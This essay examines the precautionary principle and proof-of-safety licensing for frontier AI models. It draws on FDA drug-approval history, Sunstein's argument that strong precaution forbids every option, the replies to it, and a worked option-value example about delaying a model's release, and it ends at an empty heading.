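# The precautionary principle, permissionless innovation and proof-of-safety rules for frontier AI

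## Proof of safety, precaution and the burden of proof

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A proof-of-safety rule legally requires the developer of such a model to show that it is safe before training or releasing it. Some AI researchers have proposed a requirement of this kind, which they call "affirmative safety". Supporters often appeal to the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law about how to act when the evidence of danger is incomplete, and a Hawaii bill on AI cites the principle by name. The opponents' main arguments also come from older disputes, over pesticides, genetically modified crops and the internet, and concern precaution in general.

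### What a gate can vary

Drug approval is a familiar example of a proof-of-safety rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse the application if the maker's tests "do not show that such drug is safe" under the conditions on its label, or if the agency has too little information to tell. The agency does not have to find that the drug is dangerous.

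American drug law took more than half a century to reach this form. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts the stages. Congress changed different parts of the rule at different times, and a proof-of-safety rule for AI has the same parts.

One part of a proof-of-safety rule is who bears the burden of proof. Under the first US federal drug law, of 1906, makers submitted nothing before sale, and the government had to show that a drug's label was false and misleading before it could take the drug off the market. After a 1912 amendment, it also had to prove intent to defraud. Officials took the seller of Banbar to court for promoting the horsetail weed extract as a diabetes treatment. They produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the seller. Congress moved the burden to manufacturers only after a poisonous ingredient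 in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed 107 people. From 1938, manufacturers had to show that a drug was safe before marketing it.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. According to an FDA history, the 1938 law left open which kinds of tests a maker had to run. In 1962 Congress also required makers to show that a drug works, by "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies, which the FDA typically took to mean two successful trials. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by FDA leaders Prasad and Makary (2026), announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would now normally be enough. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* describes this as a change of policy under an unchanged statute. The change applies only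 to effectiveness, but it shows how far a standard can move while the burden stays with the maker. A duty to show that an AI model is "safe" could mean passing a fixed set of tests, which a developer might manage in weeks, or demonstrating that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, which a developer might never manage.

A proof-of-safety rule must also set when the proof is due. Drug makers need approval before human trials and again before sale. For a frontier model, the main choice is between requiring proof before training and requiring it before release. If proof is required only before release, the developer can first build the model, run it on its own computers and store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where a thief might reach them. Requiring proof before training covers those dangers, but at that point there is no model to test. A drug maker can at least test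 a drug on animals before human trials, while an AI developer would have to argue from smaller models and its plans for safeguards.

Lastly, a proof-of-safety rule must specify what happens when proof is lacking or the regulator has not decided. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act in time. American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment* gives that period as 60 days. Since 1962 the agency has had to approve each drug expressly before it can be sold. Human trials, however, may start without express approval 30 days after the sponsor files its safety information, unless the agency orders a hold. For a new AI regulator with few staff, the choice of default could matter more than the standard of proof, because it would determine whether models that nobody had examined were released or held back.

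### The two errors

An approval requirement can fail by letting a dangerous model through (a false clearance) or by holding back a safe one (a false refusal). Thalidomide shows the harm a false clearance can do. A German firm sold it in Western Europe as a sleeping pill, and doctors there linked it to the birth of thousands of malformed babies. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the market. Delay is a temporary false refusal, and complaints that the FDA was too slow led Congress in 1992 to make drug companies pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, as Meadows recounts.

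A stricter standard of proof usually lets through fewer bad products but rejects more good ones. Eyewire's *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals* explains that the custom of asking for two trials guarded against drugs that succeed in one by chance. Suppose that a useless drug has a 1-in-20 chance of passing a trial by luck, and that a useful drug passes four times in five. If the maker must pass two independent trials, the useless drug gets through only once in 400 attempts. But the useful drug passes both trials only 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the share of useful drugs rejected rises from 20 per cent to 36. Whether the stricter standard is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. More accurate tests can reduce both errors together, which no change in the burden of proof can do.

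### The precautionary principle in its own texts

The precautionary principle has a precursor in the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of 1970s German environmental policy. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that by 2003 variants of the principle had appeared in at least fourteen international documents, and that its many definitions were incompatible with one another. Three texts cover most of the range of definitions.

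The earliest of them is the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). Sands and Galizzi (2012), in *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7 on a World Charter for Nature*, record a vote of 111 to 1, with the United States against and 18 abstentions. Paragraph 11 requires proponents of activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature" to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. It adds that where the possible adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". This second standard is stricter because it applies however large the expected benefits are. Applied to AI, it would stop every frontier model, since nobody fully understands the potential effects of any of them.

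Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is much milder. It covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Where such a threat exists, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for inaction but does not require action, and the word "full" presupposes that some evidence already exists. Governments remain free to reject a measure because it costs too much, and they are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The text does not assign a burden of proof, so a government can comply with it while still requiring regulators to show that a threat exists.

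Under the weak precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Sunstein accepts this principle and describes weak versions as ones "to which no reasonable person could object".

In January 1998, 32 activists, scholars, scientists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and produced a statement that went further than Rio. The statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), applies to any "threats of harm to human health or the environment", not only "serious or irreversible" ones. Rio only rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement says that "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects,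 and it does not require the measures to be cost-effective. It also adds, as Rio does not, that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

Of these two texts, only Wingspread shifts the burden of proof, which the Charter had already done sixteen years earlier. Sunstein finds Wingspread's first sentence only mildly more aggressive than Rio and considers the reversal of the burden the larger step. He adds that "everything depends" on what the party with the burden must show, which the statement does not specify. The organisers wrote in their report of the meeting that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Two months later, their fact sheet in *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) required proponents to demonstrate that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative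 existed. A dangerous technology that people badly need could therefore pass the second test despite failing the first.

In the sense that matters for AI, the strong precautionary principle requires an activity that may cause harm to wait until its proponent shows that it is safe. A rule can reverse the burden of proof without going this far. The law professor Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein reproduces, distinguishes four versions of the principle. In the first and mildest, uncertainty does not preclude regulation. In the second, regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which they expect harm. The third and fourth require those who favour the activity to show that it presents "no appreciable risk". If they cannot, the third version lets the activity go on with the best available protective technology, while the fourth prohibits it. Only the fourth is a proof-of-safety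 rule, because it would stop an AI developer who could not prove safety, whereas the third would require only better safeguards.

Drug approval shows that a precautionary approval requirement can operate for decades without anyone having to prove that a product is harmless. The Wingspread organisers' fact sheet lists drug approval among the laws that are already more precautionary than most. Yet the U.S. Code also directs the FDA to weigh benefits and risks in a structured way, and the agency approves drugs with known side effects.

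### Rules before harm and rules after it

Ex ante rules, such as licences, apply before an activity starts, and ex post rules, such as a right to sue for damages, apply after harm has occurred. Governments commonly use both. The Rio Declaration provides for environmental impact assessment before a risky project goes ahead (Principle 17) and for liability and compensation once people have suffered damage (Principle 13).

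The participants at Wingspread thought that the law leaned too far towards the second kind. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network, most existing rules dealt with cleaning up and controlling damage, and victims had the difficult task of proving which product had caused it. Permissionless innovation is the opposite preference, a policy default under which people may try new technology without prior approval and the law deals with harms as they appear. Many rules are possible between this default and a proof-of-safety rule. For instance, a duty to publish test results applies before release, but a developer who has fulfilled it doesn't need anyone's approval.

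### Precaution in the debate on AI

Writers on AI have used both the weak and the strong principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues from a version close to Rio's. It holds that although experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, the harm would be so great that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction. It concludes that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI. This step of the argument places a duty on governments but does not require developers to prove anything.

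Kyler, who directs the Center for a Sustainable Coast in Georgia, quotes the 1998 Wingspread statement and applies it to AI in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, an August 2026 essay in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. (He omits the word "fully" before "established", as does one of Sunstein's two quotations of it, which makes the statement sound a little bolder than it was.) Kyler writes that the principle "flips the burden of proof". He wants governments to require rigorous evaluation of the dangers in advance instead of trying to repair the damage later. He does not specify what a developer would have to show, or what would happen to a model whose developer could not show it. Depending on the answers, his proposal could be a modest testing requirement or a prohibition.

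Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including strict regulation and doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule against risky steps therefore forbids every option.

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argues that the precautionary principle gives bad guidance. He says that rules that start from worst cases prevent the trial and error by which people discover what a technology is good for and how to cope with its faults.

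The two objections are hard to combine. If Sunstein is right, the principle forbids holding a technology back as firmly as it forbids releasing it, so it cannot have the bias against new technology that Thierer objects to. A critic who uses both objections must hold that the principle gives no guidance as written but is biased as people apply it. Sunstein comes close to this view. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people attend to some risks and overlook others, for instance by fearing losses more than they value equal gains.

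## Sunstein's argument that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option

Sunstein argues in the 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle cannot be followed at all. Many critics object instead that it costs too much, since a society that paid to remove every conceivable danger would soon be poor. Sunstein calls this the simplest criticism and thinks it overlooks the fact that poverty is dangerous too. A principle that required people to guard against every danger would also require them to guard against poverty.

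### The premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may take a step that creates a risk to health, safety or the environment until someone has shown that the step is safe.
2. In the cases where people invoke the principle, every available step creates such a risk, including strict regulation and doing nothing, and nobody can show that any of them is safe.
3. The principle therefore forbids every available step.

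The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the principle has to reject one of them.

Premise 1 rests on Sunstein's definition of the strong principle as a requirement to regulate whenever there is a possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative" and even if regulation is expensive. He asks for some scientific plausibility, because nobody thinks one person's unsupported worry should be enough. But he sets this threshold very low, and any risk that meets it creates a presumption in favour of strict controls.

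This definition is about regulating risky activities, whereas premise 1 forbids risky steps of any kind. Sunstein gets from one to the other by treating a regulation as another step that may cause harm, a move several of his critics reject. He relies on it again in *Precautions & nature* (2008), where he writes that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". This is a slightly stronger charge than saying the principle forbids every option, because a rule that requires something it also forbids contradicts itself.

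Premise 2 depends on regulation creating risks, and Sunstein describes three ways it can. Regulation may take away the benefits of an activity, as when strict testing delays a useful medicine. It may push people towards a substitute with its own dangers. It may also make people poorer and therefore less healthy. Premise 2 applies broadly mainly because of this effect on income, which extends to any expensive regulation.

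### Arsenic in drinking water

An early environmental dispute of George W. Bush's presidency was over whether to lower the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst-case estimate that Sunstein cites, the old limit would lead to 112 deaths a year. On the most favourable estimate, the new limit would save only five lives a year. The new limit would cost more than $200 million a year.

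The strong principle seems to rule out the old limit, since 112 deaths are possible and nobody could show that 50 parts per billion was safe. But the new limit had risks too. Christine Todd Whitman, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said the cost of removing natural arsenic had already forced some water companies in the West and Midwest to close. Their customers had then dug wells, which had worse water.

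The cost might also kill people. Sunstein cites an estimate that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, through its effect on incomes. At that rate, spending $200 million a year would lead to about 28 deaths a year, which he rounds to "perhaps as many as thirty". Nobody could show that the new limit was safe either, so the strong principle forbids it too, along with any limit in between.

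An official free to compare the two options could make some progress. A second estimate, of one death per $15 million, implies about 13 deaths a year from the cost of the new limit. *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein's shorter version of the argument, gives a third estimate of one death per $50 million, or four a year. The new limit does more good than harm on all three estimates if it saves 112 lives, but only on the third if it saves five, so the official would need better evidence about arsenic and about how lost income affects health. Under the strong principle, such evidence would not help unless it showed one of the options to be safe, because the principle forbids risky options without ranking them.

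Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates. He notes that researchers dispute whether regulatory spending causes deaths at all, and claims only that reasonable people believe it does. That claim is enough to argue against a principle that applies even when the evidence of harm is speculative, but not against one that requires good evidence.

### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant might have a catastrophic accident, and its owner cannot prove that it never will, so the strong principle seems to require a ban. But a country without nuclear power would probably burn more coal and other fossil fuels, which contribute to global warming. Sunstein writes that by 2100 warming might raise the mean temperature by 4.5 degrees Celsius, cost well over five trillion dollars a year, and cause a significant number of deaths from malaria. He notes that China had turned to nuclear power partly to reduce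 its greenhouse gases and other air pollution. Because a ban on nuclear power also creates serious risks, the strong principle forbids the ban too.

The same difficulty can arise after an accident. The Soviet Union evacuated and resettled 400,000 people because of the fallout from Chernobyl. Sunstein quotes Maurice Tubiana, who had reviewed the risks of radiation, as saying that someone should have compared the harm the resettlement prevented with the anxiety, illness, depression and suicides that resettlement can cause. Both staying and moving were dangerous, so a rule to be cautious could not settle which to choose.

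This example depends on which alternatives are available. Sunstein says that a ban would increase the use of fossil fuels "in light of current options". In a footnote, he accepts that a country might sensibly move away from both coal and nuclear power towards solar energy, though he thinks such alternatives have problems of feasibility and expense. If a safe and affordable alternative existed, premise 2 would be false for that case, and the strong principle would clearly require its use.

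Defenders of precaution emphasize this possibility. The law professor Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that the principle helps people find alternatives. He cites Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who hold that many supposed conflicts between risks were hypothetical, never appeared in practice, or were adequately handled by precautionary regulation. The longer text of the Wingspread statement, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, also calls for "an examination of the full range of alternatives". These points show that premise 2 is a factual claim that must be checked case by case. Sunstein can still answer that most alternatives cost money, but that answer relies on the disputed link between spending and deaths.

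### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that many people find the strong principle useful, even though it forbids every option, because they apply it to some of the risks they face and overlook the others. He attributes this to five habits of thought.

The best known is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. In experiments, people who had received a coffee mug, a chocolate bar or a pair of binoculars valued it far more than people who had not. People see a new technology's harms as losses from what they have now, and its benefits only as gains they might never receive. On this account, opponents of genetically modified food see the possible damage to ecosystems clearly but give little weight to cheaper and healthier food for poor countries. People also worry less about familiar risks, such as driving, than about new ones of the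 same size.

Loss aversion often goes with a belief that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. Most people think that natural chemicals are safer than artificial ones, but 85 per cent of the toxicologists in one survey disagreed. Sunstein also cites researchers' estimate that ionising radiation caused 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from artificial sources.

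The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people lists of well-known men and women, and people thought that each list had more of whichever sex was more famous on it. Sunstein uses the heuristic to explain attitudes to nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island made the danger vivid to Americans, whereas France had no comparable experience and no strong movement to ban the technology.

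Strong feelings can also lead people to ignore probability almost entirely, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. For the $20 loss, the median answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1 per cent to $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. In a similar experiment on arsenic, Sunstein found that a tenfold increase in the risk of death from cancer made less difference to what people would pay when he described the cancer in emotional terms.

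The most general of the five habits is system neglect, in which people fix one problem without seeing how the remedy affects everything else. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region. Many of them, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters. They added cattle, for example, without foreseeing overgrazing. Those who succeeded either took small, reversible steps or considered the whole range of effects at once. In New York, parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, but changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks.

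None of these experiments tested people applying the precautionary principle. They make Sunstein's explanation plausible, but they do not show how often officials who invoke the principle make these mistakes. Sunstein acknowledges that other habits of thought lead people to take too little precaution. Officials may neglect dangers that will not appear for years. People tend to be too optimistic, and they may play down a risk to avoid feeling anxious. The legal scholar David Dana, whom Sachs cites, therefore defends the principle as a corrective for cases where people must accept a certain loss now to prevent an uncertain one later.

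Sunstein accepts that this practical defence sometimes works, but he argues that health and the environment are often at stake on both sides, and that the people who would gain from a new technology may be just as easy to overlook. With AI, it is hard to know whether people are more likely to overlook the risks or the benefits. They cannot recall past examples of an unprecedented catastrophe, or of patients helped by a drug that nobody has yet discovered.

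### Raising the threshold

One way to avoid Sunstein's conclusion is to raise the threshold at which the principle applies. Sachs limits it to serious threats and rejects its use where there is no credible evidence of a risk. The principle can then forbid one option without forbidding the other. In the arsenic case, it would forbid the old limit and permit the new one if the evidence on cancer passed the threshold, the evidence that regulatory spending causes deaths did not, and the danger from private wells was too small or too local to count.

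The philosopher of science Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a fixed threshold is not enough, because the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own harms also pass the threshold. In the case of nuclear power, global warming could probably meet any standard of severity and evidence that a reactor accident could meet. A higher threshold therefore makes paralysis rarer but does not rule it out.

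A defender might go further and compare the sizes of the risks, arguing for instance that global warming is far more dangerous than the effort to prevent it. Sunstein welcomes this, but he says that people who weigh the risks of regulating against the risks of not regulating are doing what he recommends, and that the principle is then no longer very distinctive.

### Whose burden is it?

The Wingspread statement places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity". A chemical company that wants to sell a solvent has that burden, and on a natural reading the agency that restricts the solvent does not. Sachs builds this into his definition of the strong principle, under which regulation should presumptively apply to an activity or product that poses serious threats, and the proponent of that activity or product has the burden of overcoming the presumption. If the principle applies only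 to private activities, premise 1 misdescribes it, because the principle does not cover regulation and so does not forbid it.

This removes the contradiction, but it raises the question of why harm caused by regulation should not count. One answer is that duties not to cause harm are stronger than duties to do good. For example, it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. Steel argues that this answer works against the defenders of precaution. A government that enacts a regulation is acting, so its duty not to cause harm through the regulation would be stronger than its duty to protect the public by regulating.

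The philosopher Per Sandin offers a different answer, which Steel also rejects. Sandin says that people always take precautions against some particular danger. On this view, a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is irrelevant in that context. Steel replies that anyone deciding on good medical practice ought to consider resistance. Leaving it out, he says, makes the mistake Sunstein describes of looking at one danger at a time.

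A defender can make the principle coherent by applying it only to private activities. Sunstein's argument then no longer shows that the principle contradicts itself, but the arsenic example still shows that following it might do more harm than good.

### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel's own solution does count the harm that a precaution may do. He treats the precautionary principle as a template with blanks for the kind of harm, the amount of evidence required, and the precaution to take. Filling in the blanks produces a particular version, such as a rule that bans any activity that could do irreversible harm. He then adds a consistency requirement, under which a version can justify a precaution only if that version does not also recommend against the precaution. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly, a requirement he calls efficiency.

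In effect, Steel turns Sunstein's objection into a test. On the assumptions of the nuclear example, a version that bans any energy policy with a possible catastrophic outcome fails, because banning reactors could itself lead to catastrophic global warming. The defender must then fill one of the blanks differently, perhaps by asking for stronger evidence or by requiring better safety equipment instead of a ban. Sometimes no version will work, and Steel gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a pre-emptive war in those circumstances, the principle could not justify one.

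A further rule, that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, limits how far anyone can adjust the blanks. A defender therefore cannot avoid inconsistency by demanding near-certainty before any precaution. It is less clear what stops someone from defining the harm so narrowly that only the risk they already fear counts. Applying the test honestly also requires finding out what harm the precaution might do. Steel's requirement is thus an answer to the charge of paralysis, but it also gives Sunstein much of what he wanted, which was for regulators to look at the risks on both sides.

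### Did Sunstein attack a straw man?

Sachs accuses Sunstein of attacking a version of the principle that few people hold. He says Sunstein's definition is far more extreme than the Wingspread statement, which scholars often treat as the standard example of strong precaution, and that it instead resembles two obscure texts. One is a 2002 statement to a Senate subcommittee by Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, who wanted to stop certain activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". The other is a declaration from a 1994 conference on European seas. Sachs adds that Sunstein himself wrote in a later book, *Laws of Fear*, that the strongest version may be one that "no one is ultimately willing to hold".

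According to Sachs, most versions of the principle leave room for risks that society finds acceptable. They shift the burden of proof but let the legislature decide what the proponent must show. It could require evidence of no substantial harm, the use of the best available safety technology, or even proof that an activity's benefits outweigh its risks, in which case the company would do the cost-benefit analysis instead of the government. Sachs also points out that regulators could respond to a serious threat by requiring warnings or restricting where an activity takes place, rather than banning it.

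Sunstein had partly anticipated the charge. In the 2003 article he wrote that his definition matched what many of the principle's most enthusiastic supporters believed and, with modest changes, fit many of the legal texts. The World Charter for Nature, which only the United States voted against, supports him because its wording on poorly understood activities is about as strict as his definition. But the Wingspread statement supports Sachs because it leaves the standard of proof open. The paralysis argument is therefore strongest against the Charter's wording and weakest against rules that accept some level of risk.

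If the legislature may choose any standard of proof, as Sachs's defence allows, the principle alone determines very little. Sachs compares it to broad constitutional ideas such as due process, whose meaning courts have worked out case by case, and insists that it still establishes who bears the burden of proof. Supporters of a proof-of-safety rule for AI who take this view have to defend a particular standard of safety, because the principle does not supply one.

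### Releasing a model and withholding it

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and must decide whether to release it. If the developer releases it, someone might use it to design a biological weapon or attack computer networks. If the developer withholds it, researchers might take longer to find a treatment for some disease, network defenders might lack a useful tool, and customers might turn to another company's less-tested model. All of these harms are plausible enough to pass Sunstein's threshold, and nobody could prove that none of them will happen. Premise 2 therefore seems true of frontier AI. A strong precautionary principle that applied to every step would forbid the developer to release the model and forbid the government to block the release.

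This result does not favour release. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who also rejected the precautionary principle, wanted to replace it with a principle of "resilience", because he thought nature and society can absorb even strong shocks. Sunstein rejects that principle too, saying that some systems are resilient, many are not, and "everything depends on the facts". A legislator who cites the paralysis argument as a reason to leave AI unregulated needs another premise, such as Wildavsky's confidence that society will recover from whatever goes wrong.

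Steel's test shows what a supporter of restrictions would have to argue. Take the rule "if there is a plausible way for an action to cause many deaths, ban it". Withholding the model might cause many deaths by delaying medical research, so the rule also bans withholding it and fails the test. A more careful version might apply only to disasters that could kill millions of people at once, and require a few months' delay for testing instead of a ban. This version passes unless the delay itself could plausibly cause a disaster on that scale. Opponents might argue that it could, for instance by giving a hostile government time to gain a decisive military lead. The two sides would then have to argue about how plausible that is and whether a shorter delay would avoid it.

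### A single licensing rule

Premise 1 covers every risky step, but proposals for AI legislation do not usually ask a government to avoid every risk. A proof-of-safety statute might require a licence to release a model above a certain level of capability. It would apply only to that activity, and would specify who needs a licence and who grants it. Congress could pass the statute without releasing a model, so the statute would not forbid its own enactment. It also would not forbid a developer to withhold a model, even though withholding it might do harm.

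Sachs points out that American law contains many such rules, including the FDA's approval of new drugs. Pesticide makers must satisfy the EPA that a product will not have unreasonable adverse effects on the environment before they may sell it. Large industrial plants need air pollution permits, and hazardous waste sites also need permits. In each case the activity is illegal until the applicant has met the standard, and agencies do grant permission. Sachs concedes that strong precaution cannot be the rule for every danger, but he sees no reason why it should not govern particular areas.

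Sunstein says that "no society can be highly precautionary with respect to all risks", so every society has to choose which risks to take precautions against. He cites Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found that Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease. Sunstein opposes banning all pesticides but supports precautions against those that appear, on existing evidence, to create a significant risk, even without conclusive proof. The equivalent for AI would be a rule for models that have shown dangerous capabilities rather than for all AI.

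A licensing rule can be coherent and still be a bad idea. Sachs observes that the United States has had FDA review for decades while developing the most innovative and profitable drug industry in the world. This shows that review did not paralyse the industry, but not how many useful drugs were late or never arrived. He admits that permit systems can be burdensome and open to political favouritism, and that an agency without enough money or staff may provide only the appearance of control. His example is the lax oversight before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

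The only part of the paralysis argument that still applies to a licensing rule is the demand to count the risks on both sides. Sachs agrees that legislators should try to identify what they would be giving up, but he doubts that they and their staff can carry out a full quantitative comparison before passing a law. He adds that cost-benefit analysis depends on "heroic modeling assumptions" when both the probability and the nature of the harm are uncertain. Sunstein instead offers the balancing of costs and benefits as the better foundation for difficult choices, in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005). Sachs's doubt is reasonable for frontier AI, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. But legislators could still list the main risks of releasing and of withholding a model, and state how good the evidence is for each.

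They would also have to decide whether the regulator should make this comparison for each model. Congress could make it once, when it passes the law, and tell the regulator to consider only whether a model is dangerous. The regulator would then have to refuse a model with a small risk of serious misuse, even if the model could have helped hospitals or power companies prevent attacks. Alternatively, the law could direct the regulator to weigh the harm of refusal in every decision, much as the FDA must weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. The developer could still have the burden of proof, but it would have to show that the risks of release were acceptable given the risks of refusal.

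## Sunstein's exceptions for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein thinks a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, yet he defends special precautions against two kinds of harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, an article he circulated as a draft in 2005, proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle and a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. The first calls for regulators to pay to keep a choice open, and the second calls for them to take extra care over the worst outcomes, even when nobody can say how likely those are.

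### Paying to keep a choice open

Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a loss would be permanent and regulators do not know how likely or how large it is. He argues that they should then be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent the loss later. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Sunstein takes the idea from finance, where an investor can buy the right to purchase a share at a fixed price in the future and let that right lapse if the share does badly.

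The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had applied this reasoning to the environment in 1974. A government that preserves an old forest today can still let developers build there in ten years, but if it lets them build today, it cannot get the old forest back. Preserving the forest is therefore worth something beyond the enjoyment people get from it in the meantime. That extra value is limited, so a government that followed the principle would allow development if the cost of preventing it were high enough.

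Every decision is irreversible in the sense that nobody can return to the moment before it. The principle is therefore useful only if it is limited to decisions that could do serious harm and would be impossible or very difficult to undo.

Even then, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Sunstein's main example is global warming. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a country that delays cutting emissions cannot easily reverse the effect. But a country that spends heavily on cleaner power stations cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be milder than scientists feared. With AI, a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, which is a reason to delay. But patients may die waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped researchers find, and those deaths are also irreversible, which is a reason to hurry.

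### When waiting is worth it

An invented example shows what option value depends on. A developer has a model that people could use for two periods. If the model is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each period. There is a 0.1 probability that it is harmful, in which case releasing it causes a single loss of 150 that nobody can undo. Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3.

If the only choice were between releasing the model now and never releasing it, the developer should release it.

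Suppose instead that the developer can wait one period, after which researchers will know whether the model is harmful. The developer then releases the model only if it is safe, and collects one period's benefit. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, three times as much as releasing now. The developer gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the risk of losing 150.

The result is very different if nobody can learn anything without releasing the model. After one period the probability of harm is still 0.1, but only one period of benefit remains, so release is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6. The developer would then do better to abandon the model, so waiting reduces the project's value from 3 to 0.

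Real tests would fall in between. If a test always passes a safe model and catches a harmful one with probability *d*, then waiting and releasing whatever passes is worth 9 − 15 × (1 − *d*). This is more than 3 only if *d* is above 0.6, so with these numbers a delay for testing is worthwhile if the test would catch more than six in ten harmful models.

The developer might also learn from a small release. Suppose a tenth of the customers try the model in the first period, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and the trial shows whether the model is safe. The plan is worth 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 15 = 8.4, almost as much as waiting for a perfect test. But if a single malicious customer could cause the whole loss of 150, the plan is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 150 = −5.1. A small trial is therefore a good way to learn about harms that grow with the number of users, but not about a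 harm that one user can cause.

The example also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw a harmful model early enough to limit the loss to 15, releasing it now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 15 = 16.5, and waiting would be a mistake even with a perfect test. In the original example, a perfect test makes waiting better by 6, so release would become the better choice if delay caused further permanent losses of more than 6.

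Not knowing enough about a frontier model is a reason to delay it only if the delay will produce the missing knowledge. Anyone who appeals to option value to justify a delay therefore has to say what people would learn during it, and how.

### Why catastrophes need special care

Sunstein gave three grounds for the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophe, which is its probability multiplied by its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of ten million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, but few people would worry about it as much as about a certain loss of 10,000 lives. Second, politicians have a motive to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Third, regulators may have no probabilities to work with.

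Some evidence suggests that the American government neglects catastrophic risks. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, observed that no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had tried to put a value on reducing the harm from pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI. The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He mentions the habit of ignoring small probabilities, and adds that whoever pays to prevent a pandemic receives only part of the benefit and that voters do not reward leaders for averting a disaster 50 years away.

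An official could correct for neglect and delay without any special principle by counting large harms at their full expected value. But these calculations become unreliable when the harm is extreme. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gives $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600 million, and a one-in-100,000 chance has an expected cost of $6 billion. Nobody could tell these two probabilities apart for a new technology, yet the choice between them might decide whether a regulation looked worthwhile.

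Past experience can also mislead, because in some fields extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 index of American shares between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent. Phillips-Robins calculates that it would have been about 16 per cent if monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread. Deaths from pandemics and wars are also concentrated in a few enormous events, so an average over ordinary years is a poor guide to the worst one. Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies begin with a cost-benefit analysis but not rely on it alone. If the case for a measure depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they should also be able to defend the measure in words.

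### When nobody can give a probability

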